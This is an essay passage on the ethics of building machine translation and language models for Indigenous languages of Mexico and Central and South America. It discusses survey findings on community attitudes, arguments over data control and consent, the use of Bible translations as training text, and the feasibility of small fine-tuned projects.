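For *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023) asked 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from the Americas 12 questions. The participants included Aymara, Maya, Mixe, Nahua, Quechua, Tenek and Zapotec people. The researchers found them through project websites, social media and personal contacts, and interviewed two at length. All were volunteers the researchers could reach online, so people who want nothing to do with the technology were probably less likely to take part.

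Most participants welcomed machine translation for their languages. Seventeen of the 22 said that their community did not restrict sharing the language with outsiders, and one wrote: "No one has the right to restrict the spread of the language." Everyday talk was the most popular subject for translation, with 15 votes, followed by health, education and culture with 14 each. Participants hoped to use translators in hospitals and government offices and to raise the standing of their languages.

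The participants Mager and colleagues questioned worried most about bad translations. They split 12 to 10 on whether researchers should publish an experimental system. Those in favour expected it to improve, and one opponent feared that learners would pick up its mistakes. Another participant predicted that engineers would find a language with many variants unprofitable and try to standardise it. When asked which subjects a machine should not translate, several people named ceremonies, sacred songs or Western religion.

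Opinions on ownership were more divided. Participants named the community as the proper owner of the data in about 29% of answers, the speakers who took part in 21%, and the outside researchers in 17%. These percentages fit a total of 34 answers, so people could apparently choose more than one owner. Some did not trust universities, and one said academics and libraries had recordings of their people that the people themselves could not listen to. Participants largely wanted community members to take part in the research, but only one said the research needed official permission.

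The survey supports inclusion with conditions. Mager and colleagues acknowledge that it is too small to show what Indigenous peoples in general want. It also dates from before most people had used a chatbot.

### Inclusion, control and refusal

In September 2026 Moisés Hilario López, a Mixtec mathematics engineer, argued in Mexico's Chamber of Deputies for including Indigenous languages in AI. *They Want to Erase Us From the Digital Cloud* (Saldaña and Méndez, 2026) reports that he asked in Mixtec why AI learns English, French and German but not his language, and blamed a lack of political will. He called for public money for living digital archives of Indigenous languages and for training AI on the voices of elders. He also wanted platforms to punish hatred of Indigenous-language speakers, and said Mixtec children hide their language to avoid mockery.

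The right to inclusion is strongest where a person needs a service now. Mager and colleagues point out that Mexico and Bolivia recognise Indigenous languages as national languages and so owe their speakers translated laws and official documents. Mexico has not done most of this translation, and machine translation could help people do it. Delay also harms languages such as Itza', whose remaining native speakers are all over 70 and can be recorded for an archive only while they live.

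Others want control first. Marco Martínez, an activist who speaks Ayuujk, the language of the Mixe people of Oaxaca, told a Mexican news site that there is no point in having a language in AI "if the code does not belong to us". AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) reports his argument that people wrongly expect a language to revive once an AI system learns it, and then neglect planning and passing the language on to children. The Greenlandic Wikipedia, which outsiders filled with machine translations, supports his doubt that putting a language into technology revives it. Control also matters because release is hard to reverse. A community that waits can still add its stories to a model later, but removing them after a company has trained on them usually means training the model again.

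The linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, also Ayuujk, goes further and asks whether communities need AI at all, given the water, energy and minerals it uses. She wrote in *El País* in October 2026 that in a fair economy nobody would dispute including Indigenous languages, because every language has the right to be used everywhere. In the actual economy, she fears that "we repurpose our languages to serve as vehicles for the capitalist system". She also accuses states of "glottowashing", a colleague's word for seeming to support linguistic diversity without doing so. For example, governments encourage storytelling apps in Indigenous languages but not systems for health care or the courts.

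Her alternative is *tequiología*, from *tequio*, the unpaid collective work that Mexican villagers do for the common good. She compares technology to the *milpa*, the traditional maize field, which anyone may plant without paying a licence fee. She wants each community to decide collectively, and she admits she does not know how to revive a language on anti-capitalist terms without paralysing purism.

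Mager and colleagues give a more practical reason to refuse. Some communities rely on outsiders not understanding their language when they talk with family or discuss strategy in assemblies. A translation system that helped Maya communities organise together against a mine would also let the mining company read their messages.

Monarca Lab and the Brazilian company WideLabs, the firms behind the newest Mexican project, assume that inclusion is desirable. On 6 November 2026 they announced a language model trained on Indigenous languages of Mexico. In Semana's *Entrenan una inteligencia artificial para hablar lenguas indígenas* (2026), Monarca Lab's founder, Jessica Peña, says that they do not want communities left out and that she expects results in a year. WideLabs has already built a Portuguese model that Brazilian justice institutions use to guide people to legal services, so the partners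 could eventually offer the kind of service that Aguilar Gil says governments neglect. But neither Semana nor Update Me's *Desarrollan inteligencia artificial para comprender lenguas indígenas de México* (2026) reports which languages the model will cover, where the text comes from or whether any community agreed to its use.

### Who can agree on behalf of a language?

Collective consent is easiest to picture in a town with an assembly, which can decide about its own recordings and variety of the language. But K'iche' speakers live in many towns and disagree about religion and politics, and probably about AI. Mager and colleagues note that some communities require permission from their governing body, while others have no central authority to ask.

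In May 2026, fifteen speakers of Tzotzil, Tzeltal and Ch'ol discussed whether and how they wanted to deal with AI at a workshop in Chiapas, according to Rising Voices' *Who decides if and how AI is used?* (2026). Global Voices' *Indigenous digital activists in Mexico assert their self-determination* (2025) reports that a year earlier, 47 activists who between them speak more than 20 languages of Mexico looked for common principles without adopting a single position.

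The Guatemalan Academy of Mayan Languages has the best formal claim to speak for K'iche' or Q'eqchi', because the law gives it authority over the written standard. Its approval would mean more than a company's own judgement, but it would not settle the matter for speakers of K'ub'ul, which the academy does not recognise as a language. Nheengatu presents another difficulty, because its academy did not answer and its speakers use at least four competing spellings.

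It therefore looks like a mistake to ask one body to decide for a whole language. Who decides can depend on the material. A storyteller and her town can decide about a recording, and an academy can advise on spelling. A speaker who wants to translate her own messages needs nobody's permission. Some conflicts would remain, because if one town agrees to training and its neighbour refuses, a model trained on the first town's speech will still be able to process much of the second's.

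### Do Bible translations need consent?

Mager and colleagues advise researchers to use Bible text only after consulting the community, and to avoid it in large multilingual projects that lack a close relationship with each community. They cite the colonial history of missionary translation. In Zoquipan, Manuel Mager's community in western Mexico, Christians' use of a translated Bible set off an internal conflict.

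The advice would have ruled out most of Meta's 1,600-language system and left many languages with no parallel text. Many of the Bible translations have licences that allow reuse, and plenty of Maya Christians value them. Unlike a healer's songs, scripture contains no community secrets.

The better objection is that a model trained on little besides scripture will write K'iche' like scripture for everyone, including speakers who reject the religion. A publisher's licence does not address that. Consultation would help only if it led developers to add other text or to tell users where the model's language comes from. The case for explicit consent is much stronger for recordings, ceremonial texts and private messages, because nobody published them for general use. The same reasoning favours using the Nheengatu Constitution, which the state translated so that citizens could read and use it.

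### Can small projects be good enough?

Communities gain little from controlling systems that do not work. The Nheengatu results are encouraging. One training run of the smaller model took about 1.3 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, which a university or a language academy could afford to rent. The translators' two years of work and the transcribed conversations were the scarce resources.

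It is not yet clear whether the output is useful. No speaker has rated the Nheengatu system, and IBM's researchers had earlier found that automatic scores for their own Nheengatu translator did not match what speakers considered useful. Carraro and colleagues plan to pay speakers to judge 75 items. The Q'eqchi' experiment suggests that a system needs some minimum number of real sentences, since generating more from a dictionary did not make up for the lack of them.

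None of these projects is independent of the large companies. The Nheengatu and Indian teams fine-tuned Meta's NLLB-200, the Q'eqchi' team used Google's mT5, and Google funds FLORES+ Mayas. Meta's licence for NLLB-200 allows Carraro and colleagues to offer their model only for non-commercial use. A community that insisted on owning every part of its translator could not use the Spanish and English these models have already learned, and its results would be much worse.

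A community that refuses to share its data cannot withdraw text that is already available. GPT-5.5 evidently learned Yucatec Maya from such text, since it came first for captions in that language in 2026 without any examples. A community can still decide about its recordings, unpublished stories and translators' time, which are sources of the everyday language that models lack most. Meta's partner programme accepted collections of this kind from institutions without publishing the terms, so a community negotiating with a company has no earlier agreement to compare with its own.
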